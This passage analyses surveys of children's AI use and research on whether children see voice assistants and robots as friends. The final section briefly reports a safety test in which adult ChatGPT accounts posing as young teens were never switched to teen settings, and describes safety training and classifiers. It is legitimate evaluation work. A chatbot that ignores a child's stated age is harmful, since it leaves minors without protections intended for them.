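The closest comparison is the first Census of children's AI use, which Common Sense Media (2026) published in June. Despite its name, it is a sample survey. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 boys and girls aged 9 to 17 between March 18 and March 26, 2026. Wakefield started the Girl Scouts survey about two weeks earlier and finished on March 19, so new products are unlikely to explain any differences between the two.

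### How SSRS chose the children

SSRS has a standing panel of adults, most of whom it recruits by picking postal addresses at random. For the Census it invited panel members who were parents and paid both parent and child afterward. It asked parents with several children of the right age to choose the one with the most recent birthday. Without this rule, a parent might pick the child who talks most about ChatGPT. SSRS had tested the questions on six children beforehand and reworded some.

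The Census supports the worry that parents who answer online surveys aren't typical. In its raw sample, 66% of parents were online "almost constantly", compared with 53% of the parents SSRS was trying to represent. SSRS corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from children whose parents were online that often. Girl Scouts of the USA doesn't list internet use among the traits used to weight its earlier surveys.

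The margin of error is 3.8 points for the whole sample. About 600 of the children were aged 9 to 12, going by the published age breakdown, so the margin on a result near 17% for that group is about 4 points. The survey's main weakness is its response rate, which was about 4% counting everyone who declined at any stage, from joining the panel to taking this survey. Random recruitment can't fully prevent bias if the families who decline differ from those who accept.

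Even so, Common Sense Media published its question wording, weighting method and response rate, which the Girl Scouts did not. Its lower figures are also easier to believe because it lobbies for stronger protection of children from AI, and so gains more from alarming numbers than from reassuring ones.

| Subject | Girl Scouts survey | Common Sense Media, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI use | 56% of girls aged 8 to 10, 60% at 11 to 13 | 17% at ages 9 to 12, 28% at 13 to 15, 30% at 16 to 17 |
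| Taking feelings to AI | 51% of girls aged 11 to 13 have asked for help when sad, anxious or lonely | Among AI users, 29% at ages 9 to 12, 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 to 17 have discussed feelings or personal problems |
| AI or a person? | 27% prefer AI for things they don't want to discuss with a parent | 5% of all children would go to a chatbot first about feelings, 56% to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend |
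| Homework | 47% think AI is better than their parents at helping | 14% of children aged 9 to 12 would ask a chatbot first |
| Lessons on judging AI's answers | 42% | 42% at ages 9 to 12, from a school or teacher |
| Closeness | 65% of voice-assistant users see the device as a friend | 11% of AI users sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do |

The two surveys have similar figures for lessons, which suggests that their samples are alike in some respects. Their results for Black children are also similar in one way. More Black girls than girls overall told Wakefield that AI is better than their parents at helping with homework. In the Census, 53% of Black children who use AI used it for schoolwork at least once a week, as did 55% of Latino children and 44% of White children.

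### Why is daily use so much lower?

The gap in daily use is far too wide to be explained by sampling error. Even among the oldest teenagers in the Census, the share who used AI daily was only half that of the 11- to 13-year-olds in the Girl Scouts survey. Including weekly users raises the Census figure for ages 9 to 12 to 44%, which is still below the Girl Scouts' figures for daily use.

The definition of AI probably explains part of the gap. SSRS showed the children a short description of AI that gave chatbots, AI summaries in search results, image and video generators, learning tools and writing assistants as examples, but did not mention Alexa or Siri. When the children later named the AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and only 1% named a virtual assistant such as Alexa or Siri. Wakefield did ask the girls about voice assistants. If those questions came first, many girls would have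 had Alexa in mind when asked about daily AI use.

Alexa would have to account for much of the daily use, though. If 17 of every 100 girls aged 8 to 10 use the kinds of AI covered by the Census every day, 39 of the other 83 would have to talk to a voice assistant every day for the total to reach 56. That could happen in homes with a smart speaker, but it seems high for all American girls of that age.

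The answer options may also have contributed to the difference between the surveys. The Census offered a long list from "almost constantly" to "never", so a girl who uses ChatGPT on most school days could accurately choose "a few times per week". If Wakefield only asked whether she used AI at least once a day, she might well have said yes.

Bogus respondents, a problem in opt-in panels, could also explain part of the gap. If 18% of the answers were bogus, as in Pew's test with adults, and all of those claimed daily use, a true rate of 17% would appear as 32%. The other explanations would still have to account for most of the gap.

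Surveying only girls explains little or none of the gap, since boys and girls in the Census used AI at similar rates. Wakefield probably counted more things as AI, asked a looser question and reached families more attached to their devices. For chatbots and search summaries, 17% is the better estimate. The true figure is higher if voice assistants are included, but neither survey shows by how much.

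A second Common Sense Media survey suggests the same thing. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the organization's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports on 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. Only 26% of the 9- to 12-year-olds used a chatbot or companion at least once a week in their free time, so the share who did so daily must be smaller.

In the second survey, nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, compared with 58% who had used a chatbot in the June Census. Much of the difference may again come from the questions, because the second survey was about free time and left out schoolwork. Its results also show use rising with age, from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% at age 11 and 73% at age 13. The Girl Scouts survey groups ages together, so its results wouldn't show a similar rise within a group.

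### Confiding in AI

The two surveys come closer on emotional use. The Census has no separate figure for ages 11 to 13, but its figures for two other age groups give a rough estimate. Among AI users, 29% of those aged 9 to 12 and 39% of those aged 13 to 15 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Counting the younger group twice, because it includes 11- and 12-year-olds, gives an average of about 32%, compared with the Girl Scouts' 51%.

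If the 51% covers all girls that age, not just AI users, the matching Census figure is about 27%, and the gap is 24 points instead of 19.

Some of the difference must come from the wording. A girl who is sad and asks Alexa to play something cheerful has asked AI for help, but she hasn't discussed her feelings. She would count under the Girl Scouts' question but probably not under the Census question. The Girl Scouts' question also covers a girl who typed "how do I stop being nervous before a recital?" and read the answer without replying.

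Neither figure means that children do this often. In the Census, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, but only 13% did so at least once a week. Among those who had, the most common frequency was less than once a month (14% of all AI users).

The 37% of AI users who have ever talked to AI about their feelings works out at about 32% of all children, but only 5% of all children would go to a chatbot first. A headline could truthfully use either number, and readers would come away with very different impressions.

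Children's answers suggest that parents overestimate how often their children turn to them first. In the Girl Scouts survey, 92% of parents thought they were the first person their child looked to for advice. In the Census, 56% of children said they would take their feelings to a trusted adult first, and that included teachers and counselors. More would go to an adult first with health questions (73%) or decisions about the future (75%). Since the Census includes teenagers, who lean more on friends, the figure for feelings is probably higher than 56% among girls aged 5 to 13. Friends were the main alternative to adults for talking about feelings. They were the first choice of 32% of children, over six times as many as chose chatbots.

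### Which children confide in it?

Among children who used AI, 45% of those who felt lonely often or some of the time had discussed feelings with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The gap was similar between those who found it hard to make friends (48%) and those who didn't find it hard at all (31%). Of the children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media cautions that one survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

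A chatbot was the first choice for 14% of children who often felt lonely and 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Most of the unhappy children would still have gone to a person.

Household income made at least as much difference as loneliness, a result that appears only in the tables at the back of the report. Among AI users, 49% of those in households with incomes below $50,000 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 28% in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. The Census doesn't explain why, but possible reasons include the price of a therapist and parents who work evenings. Nobody has published the Girl Scouts' results by income. If Wakefield's panel leaned toward poorer families and the weighting didn't fully correct for it, the 51% would be too high.

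The Census also found that 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, rising to 48% among the lonely ones. Some of the others may not have needed it, for example if they were only complaining about a brother. Among children who had used chatbots, 17% had seen or read something they thought wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened. That figure is based on about 140 children, so its margin of error is around 10 points.

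The Census gives some reason to doubt girls' confidence in judging AI. In the Girl Scouts survey, 61% found it easy to tell whether AI's information was real. On a true-or-false question in the Census, 42% of children answered that AI can tell true things from false ones, and just 35% knew that it can't. A child who got this wrong could still be good at spotting a fake picture, but she has less reason to check a chatbot's answers if she believes it has already sorted true from false.

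### Is there any support for the friendship figures?

One child in the Census wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend," but Common Sense Media did not ask all the children whether they saw AI as a friend. The closest question was whether they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. 11% agreed, including 25% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI and 3% of AI users who never had. This doesn't contradict the Girl Scouts' 65%, because the statement is a much stronger claim than friendship, and a girl can have a friend who hardly understands her.

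The October survey is harder to reconcile with the Girl Scouts' other friendship figure, the 62% who think of AI companions or chatbots as friends. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed AI "a lot". When children named the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of 9- to 12-year-olds chose YouTube. If most girls who use chatbots regarded them as friends in any strong sense, more of them would presumably enjoy using them. Perhaps girls chose "friend" because it was the most positive answer available. Neither result is much evidence about Alexa, which the October survey's questions on chatbots and companions didn't cover.

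Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) asked the question closest to the Girl Scouts' in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, a survey of roughly 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. In the United States, 33% of the girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. That is about half the 62% in the Girl Scouts survey, although these girls were older and the word "potential" makes it easier to agree. Either girls become more skeptical in their teens or the two surveys measured different things.

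### Surveys of teenagers

Most research on AI and emotional support is about teenagers. Their answers can't be used in place of an eight-year-old's, but they show how much survey results depend on the question asked.

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. The survey covered 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. A third of the teens used companions for social interaction and relationships, which included practicing conversations and role-playing as well as friendship and emotional support. Forty-six percent saw them mainly as tools or programs.

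The 72% is probably too high for companions in the strict sense. According to Connecticut Public (2025), Common Sense Media described them as "digital friends or characters" that are available to chat at any time, and meant to exclude ordinary assistants and homework tools. But a teenager can also text ChatGPT whenever she wants. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% of teens had used any AI chatbot. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the share of teens who have used them can't be higher than that. Many of the 72% must have been thinking of general-purpose chatbots, or one of the samples was unrepresentative.

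Pew Research Center's figure for emotional support is by far the lowest. In its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teens said they had gotten emotional support from chatbots. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew surveyed 1,458 pairs, each made up of a teen aged 13 to 17 and one of the teen's parents. This is an advantage over the Girl Scouts survey because Pew can compare what parents believe with what their own children report.

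| Survey | When | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, companions | April to May 2025 | 1,060 US teens aged 13 to 17 | Using AI companions for social interaction and relationships | 33% (72% had used one for any purpose) |
| Pew Research Center | September to October 2025 | 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17, each with a parent | Getting emotional support from chatbots | 12% (64% had used one for any purpose) |
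| Bickham and colleagues | November to December 2025 | About 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in three countries | Using chatbots often or almost always to express thoughts and feelings | 31% of US users |
| Girl Scouts of the USA | March 2026 | 1,000 US girls aged 5 to 13, plus oversamples | Asking AI for help when sad, anxious or lonely | 51% of girls aged 11 to 13 |
| Common Sense Media, Census | March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 | Ever using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users |
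| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published October 2026 | 1,211 US children aged 9 to 17 | Ever using chatbots or companions in free time | 65% (nearly half at ages 9 to 12) |

In the Census, a little under 40% of all teenagers aged 13 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, about three times Pew's 12%. Pew finished its survey only five months before SSRS started the Census, and the habit probably didn't triple in that time. The difference in wording is a likelier cause. A boy who asks ChatGPT whether his girlfriend is angry with him has discussed a personal problem, but he may not feel that he received emotional support, or may not like to call it that.

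A school survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health nonprofit, is at the other extreme. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 students surveyed, aged 9 to 17, used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This group seems to include students who felt overwhelmed by chemistry homework and asked ChatGPT to explain it.

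The share of young people who turn to AI for emotional reasons ranges from about an eighth to nearly two-thirds, depending on how the pollster asks. The Girl Scouts' 51% is toward the upper end of that range, and its question is one of the broad ones. The figure is a believable estimate of how many girls aged 11 to 13 have ever asked AI for some kind of help when they were in a bad mood. It is too high as an estimate of how many confide in AI, and the Census figure of about a third of AI users that age is better for that.

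There is almost no comparable data on the youngest girls. Common Sense Media's separate survey on children up to age 8 asked 1,578 parents, and 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning, according to THE Journal's *Research* (2025). That figure doesn't show whether a six-year-old sees Alexa as a friend or talks to it when she is upset.

### Do girls differ from boys?

Three of the surveys above compared the sexes, and on the whole they don't support the idea that girls are especially drawn to AI for comfort. The Girl Scouts survey can't be used to test this because Wakefield questioned no boys.

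In the Census, 37% of boys and 37% of girls who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Girls were about as likely as boys to have practiced conversations or social skills with AI (41% and 39%). Asked where they would take their feelings first, 6% of boys and 4% of girls chose a chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. More girls than boys chose friends (35% and 28%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

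Boys and girls differed clearly in other uses of AI. More boys than girls would go to a chatbot first for help with schoolwork (27% and 19%). Among teenagers who used AI, 94% of boys and 80% of girls used it for entertainment, but at ages 9 to 12 the shares were nearly equal (91% and 90%). More boys than girls also thought they knew a lot about how AI works (25% and 15%), although the boys were no better at telling true statements about AI from false ones.

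Bickham and colleagues found that American teenage boys were more attached to chatbots than girls were. They found that 46% of boys saw chatbots as a potential friend, 13 points more than girls. Boys were also more likely to use chatbots daily (42% vs. 30%), to use them frequently for role-play (40% vs. 23%) and to call AI moderately or very important in their daily lives (48% vs. 28%). If the three countries contributed about equal numbers of teens, and half of the Americans were girls, the margin of error on the friendship gap would be roughly 6 points for a random sample, about half the size of the gap.

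These boys and girls had all used a chatbot, so the results don't describe teenagers who haven't. The results also don't quite match the Census, where boys and girls used AI about equally often. But the Census counted search summaries and homework tools as AI, and girls may use those just as much as boys do. Boys could still be the heavier users of chatbots.

Only the 2025 companion survey leans the other way. Slightly more girls than boys had tried an AI companion, with 25% of girls and 31% of boys saying they had never used one. The survey included about 530 teens of each sex, so the six-point difference is barely larger than the margin of error, before accounting for weighting. The figures also show only whether teens had ever used a companion, for any purpose.

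On this evidence, boys confide in AI about as much as girls do, and teenage boys may be readier to call a chatbot a friend. There is less evidence for younger children. The Census reports separate results for boys and girls aged 9 to 12 only on entertainment, where they were level, and none of the three surveys includes children younger than 9. To find out whether the 65% reflects something about girls, Wakefield would need to ask boys the same question.

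## What does a child mean when she calls a device a friend?

Children's idea of a friend changes a great deal between 5 and 13, the ages the Girl Scouts survey covered. In the best-known study of this change, from 1975, the psychologists Brian Bigelow and John La Gaipa analyzed what 480 children aged 6 to 14 expected of a best friend. According to a summary by Harvard's Yu Lab (2016), these expectations developed in three stages. At first, a friend was someone who lived nearby and did things with the child. Later, children expected friends to share, be loyal and stay committed. The oldest increasingly wanted friends with similar attitudes, values and interests.

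According to a Macmillan textbook, children aged 6 to 8 tend to define a best friend as someone they play with all the time and share everything with. To them, friends live close by and have interesting toys, while children who aren't friends are dull or hard to get along with.

A smart speaker does well by that standard. It is always in the kitchen, it plays songs and tells riddles whenever the girl asks, and she never has to return a toy to it. A six-year-old who calls Alexa a friend may mean no more than that, much as she does when she calls the boy next door a friend.

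A twelve-year-old usually expects more of a friend. Baylor University's *Friendships and Peer Relationships* describes how children's idea of friendship shifts from a self-centered one to one based on mutual trust and commitment, a change that both Bigelow and the psychologist Robert Selman linked to children's growing ability to reason. In Selman's account, young children see friends as whoever they are playing with at the time, and only later in childhood as people who confide in each other and keep each other's secrets. Alexa can't take a girl's side in a quarrel at school, and because it sends recordings to Amazon, it is poorly suited to keeping her secrets. If a twelve-year-old means "friend" in this sense, she is claiming far more about the device than the six-year-old did.

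But a twelve-year-old may use the word as lightly as her little sister does, because older children still like friends who are fun and close by. Parenting Science's *Friendship in children* also casts doubt on the idea that all children follow a single timeline based on age. The 65% therefore probably includes girls who mean different things by "friend," even at the same age.

The expectation of give and take changes less with age. *The Nature of Friendship* (Guilford Press, 2011), which bases friendship on mutual liking, reports that most people of any age emphasize give and take when they describe a friend. It is therefore important to know whether a girl thinks Alexa likes her back.

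### Does it think?

Children readily anthropomorphize machines, attributing human traits such as thoughts and feelings to them, but they don't attribute every trait at once. A girl can believe that Alexa thinks without believing that it feels, and she can object to someone shouting at it without believing it does either.

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, tested these beliefs separately. They showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of Alexa answering questions, a Roomba vacuuming a bedroom and Nao, a small humanoid robot, reciting lines from a movie. After each video they asked questions such as whether the machine could think, had feelings or got hungry. A "no" scored 0, and a "yes" scored from 1 (a little bit) to 3 (a lot). Using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, they found three groups of answers, which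 roughly correspond to having a mind, having experiences such as pain and fear, and deserving decent treatment.

Alexa averaged 1.06 for having a mind, close to Nao's 1.19 and well above the Roomba's 0.66. Alexa had no face or limbs, so its speech probably raised its score. Scores fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age, which puts Alexa at roughly 1.5 for a typical five-year-old and 0.5 for an eleven-year-old. Familiarity with such devices made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for age.

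Older children can still be impressed by what a machine knows. Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017), in *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, let 26 children aged 3 to 10 play with Alexa, Google Home, a toy robot called Cozmo and a chatbot app called Julie. To keep the younger ones interested, the questionnaire was a game in which two monsters disagreed about the machine and children put a sticker near the one they thought was right. All the children aged 6 to 10 who rated Alexa said it was smarter than they were, compared with 20% of the 3- and 4-year-olds. Both figures come from only a handful of children.

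The older children often judged intelligence by access to information. A seven-year-old who knew a lot about sloths quizzed both speakers about them and concluded that Google was "a little bit smarter". This is closer to how people judge an encyclopedia than how they choose a friend. Most of the children also agreed that the machines were friendly, but a child can think someone is friendly, such as a librarian, without considering her a friend.

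### Does it feel?

The children were less willing to believe that machines have feelings. In the Flanagan study, they attributed fewer experiences to Alexa than to Nao, and no more to Alexa than to the vacuum cleaner. Older children attributed fewer experiences to the machines than younger ones did. The belief that Alexa has feelings or gets upset was more closely linked to the belief that it can think than to the belief that it can feel hunger or pain.

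Children give very different answers about a more lifelike machine. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. It shook hands, talked about coral, played I Spy and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. An experimenter then interrupted the game and sent Robovie to a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that her words hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark.

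Afterwards, 60% of the children said Robovie had feelings (67% of the 9-year-olds, 70% of the 12-year-olds and 43% of the 15-year-olds), but Robovie had just told them it did. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout, following a script, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer might be controlling it. The experiment shows how children respond to a machine that convincingly claims to have feelings. Alexa made far weaker claims at the time, if any, so the 60% would be a poor estimate for a smart speaker.

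### Does it deserve fair treatment?

Of the children, 54% said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, 98% said the same about a person, and none objected to putting away a broom. Yet only 14% thought a person couldn't own Robovie, and only 11% thought a person couldn't sell it. When asked whether it was alive, 38% wouldn't answer yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not". Most of these children evidently didn't mistake the robot for a human being.

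In the Flanagan study, children also said that hitting or yelling at Alexa was "not okay" by about a medium amount, giving it an average moral treatment score of 1.95 out of 3. But the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 1.84, which was not significantly lower, so these scores are weak evidence that children see a device as a friend.

The reasons matter more than the scores here. The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences describes two 10-year-olds in the study who objected to yelling at a machine, one because the sensors might break and the other because the robot would feel sad. Flanagan suggested that some children may just object to damaging somebody's property.

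### Friends that can't think

The closest match to the Girl Scouts' question comes from a 2021 study in which Lauren Girouard-Hallam, Judith Danovitch and a colleague asked children aged 6 to 10 about a familiar voice assistant. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a commentary by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker published in *JAMA Pediatrics* the day before the Girl Scouts release, reports that 65% of those children believed such an assistant could be a friend.

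The Girl Scouts survey found exactly the same figure five years later. The match is partly luck, since the ages differ and "can be a friend" is easier to agree with than "is my friend". Still, it suggests that a result of around 65% isn't new and doesn't require a language model.

The table compares these children's answers with those about Robovie.

| What the children believed | Voice assistant, ages 6 to 10 | Robovie, age 9 | Robovie, age 12 | Robovie, age 15 |
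|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can think (assistant) or is intelligent (Robovie) | 46% | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| It can be a friend | 65% | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| They could trust it with a secret | 41% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| They would, or might, like its company when lonely | 48% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| It has feelings | No figure | 67% | 70% | 43% |

Of the children surveyed, 65% thought the voice assistant could be a friend, 19 percentage points more than thought it could think. So at least 29% of the children who accepted it as a friend did not believe it could think. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% of them would not have trusted it with a secret, although many twelve-year-olds expect to be able to trust a friend with one.

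The Robovie answers follow the same pattern. At least 17% of the children said it could be their friend without clearly saying that it had feelings. One child had a fairly clear idea of what sort of friend a robot could be. The child said Robovie wouldn't be someone to go kayaking with, but that it would be nice to be "sitting there, just talking to him about like your day".

Children do seem more likely to befriend a device if they believe it has some kind of mind. In one of the experiments in *The Minds That Matter*, published in October 2025, children were more willing to befriend robots with mental or emotional abilities than one with only bodily sensations. At around age 7 or 8, the children began to distinguish between kinds of minds when judging how nice and intelligent the robots were. A five-year-old may therefore call a device a friend without any definite idea of what goes on inside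 it.

Belief that Alexa has a mind declines with age. If seeing it as a friend declines too, the youngest girls should be the most likely to see it as one, although the release from Girl Scouts of the USA implies the opposite. The Robovie results only partly support such a decline, since 9- and 12-year-olds were about equally willing to call Robovie a friend and only the 15-year-olds were more reluctant.

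As children get older, what they trust a device to know changes, as well as how much they trust it. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021), a study presented at a psychology conference, found that 4- and 5-year-olds trusted an unfamiliar voice assistant to provide personal information about the researcher, while children aged 7 and 8 trusted it on science and culture. The younger children apparently expected it to know people, as a friend would.

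### One-sided bonds

A girl can be fond of something without believing that it likes her back. Psychologists call a one-sided emotional bond with a media figure a parasocial relationship, a term from a 1956 article by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl. A child who loves Elmo and is sad when the show ends has this kind of relationship with him. The Digital Wellness Lab (2024) extends the definition to AI technology, including voice assistants.

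According to the Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research*, a child's bond with a character grows through repeated exposure to it, imagined exchanges with it, toys that represent it and encouragement from parents. A smart speaker offers daily exposure and real exchanges instead of imagined ones. Parents may encourage the bond without meaning to, for example by telling a child to say good night to Alexa.

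Anna Hoffman, Diana Owen and Sandra Calvert looked for these bonds in a 2021 study. Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed Surveys* reports that 92 parents answered an online questionnaire and that the main analysis covered 58 children aged 3 to 10, with an average age of five and a half. The parents' answers about their children's feelings toward voice assistants fell into three groups:

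- attachment, such as finding comfort in the assistant
- personification, or treating it as though it had thoughts and feelings
- social realism, or believing that it is real

Earlier research had found the same three components in children's bonds with television characters. Children who talked more to the assistant tended to have stronger bonds with it, and the researchers concluded that each encouraged the other.

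This is reasonable evidence that some young children have such bonds with Alexa, but it doesn't show how many. Factor analysis identifies what the feelings consist of, not how common they are, and 58 families is a small sample for it. All the answers came from parents, who could see a child chatting happily to a speaker but had to guess what she felt.

Some researchers reject the word "parasocial" for talking machines. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that it describes one-sided, imagined and predictable bonds with characters, and that people now misuse it to mean "unreal". Elmo would say the same lines if the child left the room, but Alexa answers her questions. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) similarly note that AI toys can respond, unlike the stuffed animals of earlier generations. They describe two children, aged 5 and 6, who named theirs "Gremmy" and tied a bow on it.

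Banks is right that the conversation has two sides. But there is no good reason to think that Alexa is fond of the girl, so "one-sided" still describes the affection well, whatever name researchers settle on for the relationship.

### Is it like an imaginary friend?

Many young children have an imaginary companion, which can be an invisible person or a toy that they treat as alive. They may save it a seat at dinner and report what it thinks of the food. Children usually know they are making it up, and some even tell the researcher so. If Alexa were a friend of this kind, the 65% would mostly reflect healthy imaginations.

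An important difference between Alexa and an imaginary friend is that a girl decides everything her imaginary friend says, but not what Alexa says. Alexa may answer that it doesn't know, for example. She can pretend that Alexa is a princess in disguise, but it really does speak to her.

Rachel Severson, one of the researchers on the Robovie experiment, tested directly whether children were pretending in a 2010 dissertation. She asked children aged 7 and 10 about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and about comparison objects, including a stuffed animal. When a child said that one of them could feel, for example, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Kahn and colleagues report that the children's answers showed they were pretending about the stuffed animal but not about Pleo.

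Kahn and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that children are only playing along with robots. They also point out that the children in their own study largely kept to their views through a 50-minute interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. The children's behavior also fit their views. Robovie complimented each child on having orange shoes, although the shoes weren't orange, and 58% didn't correct it. Asked why, many said they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward, and one said, "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him."

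This makes pure make-believe unlikely for a robot that moves and reacts. Alexa is a harder case because it is a cylinder with a voice, and nobody seems to have asked children Severson's question about it. In *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, Festerling and Siraj (2021) challenge the idea that children only act "as if" voice assistants were human. They suggest that children who grow up with such machines may form a somewhat different idea of what is distinctively human. The girls in the survey may have had a category between person and thing that their grandparents did not have.

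### When the machine writes its own replies

None of the machines in the experiments above worked like a current chatbot. Alexa, Google Home and the other commercial products relied mostly on prepared replies, and a person controlled Robovie. Druga and colleagues noticed that children lost interest in the talking devices when these failed to understand their questions, which happens much less often with a language model.

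Research on children and language models is growing, but it isn't yet very useful for interpreting the 65%. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18. To explain why children treat chatbots as human, they use an older theory with three parts:

- People understand unfamiliar things by comparing them with what they know best, which is themselves.
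- They want to predict what a thing will do, and imagining a person inside it makes this easier.
- They want company, and are more likely to see a person in a machine when they lack it.

A chatbot encourages all three tendencies by having a human-like manner, adapting its help to the child and offering support. In the studies under review, some children made up human explanations when a conversation broke down. The theory's third part predicts that lonely girls will be more willing than other girls to call a device a friend, but the Girl Scouts' published results can't show whether they are.

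Jayathilake and Ma also found what they call "dual consciousness", in which a child regards a chatbot as both a machine and something like a person. This would explain how a girl can sincerely say that Alexa is a computer and, a minute later, that it is her friend. A survey question that allows only one answer would record only one of these views.

A child who believes a chatbot has human abilities doesn't always feel closer to it. In Kim's *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent and with both. Those who strongly believed that the chatbot could see or hear had more activity in a part of the brain involved in thinking about other people's minds when they were alone with it. They had less when a parent was there too. Kim suggests that such beliefs may go with closer attention to the chatbot's social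 cues, greater mental effort and more unease. The sample is too small for this to be more than weak evidence, but a girl might have good reason not to call a device a friend if she thinks it is watching her.

*What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (Xu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 119 children aged 4 to 8 created stories with a partner, to compare how children perceive AI and humans. Researchers could easily add the Girl Scouts' question to experiments like this, then ask children what they mean by "friend".

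### Three readings of the 65%

The girls who said yes may have been using the word loosely or playfully, though a six-year-old would hardly be stretching it, since something fun and close by fits her definition of a friend. They may have felt a real attachment to the device without expecting it to feel anything in return. Or they may have believed, wrongly, that it cared about them.

Girl Scouts of the USA leans toward interpreting "friend" as a sign of attachment. Just before giving the 65% figure, it states that many girls turn to AI "for companionship when they feel alone", though its published figures don't link that claim to the 65%.

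The mistaken belief can't explain all of the yes answers. In the 2021 study, at least 29% of the children who thought an assistant could be a friend didn't believe it could think, and something that can't think presumably can't care. Flanagan and colleagues found that the belief that Alexa has thoughts and the belief that it has feelings tended to go together, though a child might hold the second without the first. The mistake is most plausible among the youngest girls, who attribute the most to machines.

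A person can be attached to a device while knowing that it is a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 messages in online forums for owners of AIBO, a robot dog. The writers, presumably adults, often acknowledged that it was a piece of technology (75%) and often also treated it as a social being (59%). One owner told his AIBO that he loved it "all the time" and considered it part of the family. If adults can feel this way about a machine, a ten-year-old can too.

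The existing research best fits a mixture in which many girls use the word "friend" loosely, some are attached to the device, and a minority, mostly young, believe that it likes them. These proportions are a guess, and a few extra survey questions would do much to replace it with numbers.

| What the girl means by "friend" | "Does Alexa like you?" | "Do you have to pretend that?" | After a week without Alexa |
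|---|---|---|---|
| It's fun and useful | No, or she has never thought about it | Doesn't apply | She misses the music |
| It's part of a game | Yes | Yes | She gives the part to a stuffed animal |
| She is attached to it | No, or she isn't sure | Doesn't apply | She misses Alexa itself |
| She thinks it cares about her | Yes | No | She worries that Alexa is lonely |

Real answers would overlap, since a girl who thinks Alexa likes her will often be attached to it as well. It would also help to ask the same girls whether a bicycle or a favorite blanket can be a friend, as Kahn and colleagues asked about the broom. If half of them said yes to the bicycle, the 65% would be much less remarkable.

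Another test is to offer a replacement. Some children in the Druga study treated identical speakers as individuals, and when one failed to answer, they said, "ask the other Alexa". A girl who would happily swap her speaker for a new one probably values what it does. If she insists on keeping the old one even though both connect to the same service, she is more likely to be attached to the speaker itself. Researchers could also explain to her what the device can't do and see whether she still calls it a friend.

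Without such questions, a repeat of the survey that again found 65% would seem to show that girls' views had not changed, even if more talkative assistants had led many girls who used to think Alexa was fun to believe that it cares about them.

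## What happens when a child tells an AI that she is sad?

Suppose an eleven-year-old types into a chatbot, "nobody sat with me at lunch again. they wouldnt even notice if i wasnt there." She may want sympathy, or advice on what to do at lunch tomorrow. Her second sentence is probably about the cafeteria, but a school counselor would ask what she meant by it.

### From her message to the reply

The chatbot's language model may receive notes from earlier chats along with the child's message, but it may not receive her age. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sent about 1,000 messages from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote as young teenagers and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to its teen settings.

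The company has already put the model through safety training, in which reviewers mark good and bad replies to messages about sadness and the model learns to give replies like the good ones more often. Many companies also add classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of danger. If a message scores high, the app can show a crisis hotline or alert a parent. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026 for ages 13 to 17, is ordinary ChatGPT with additions of this kind, not a separate model.

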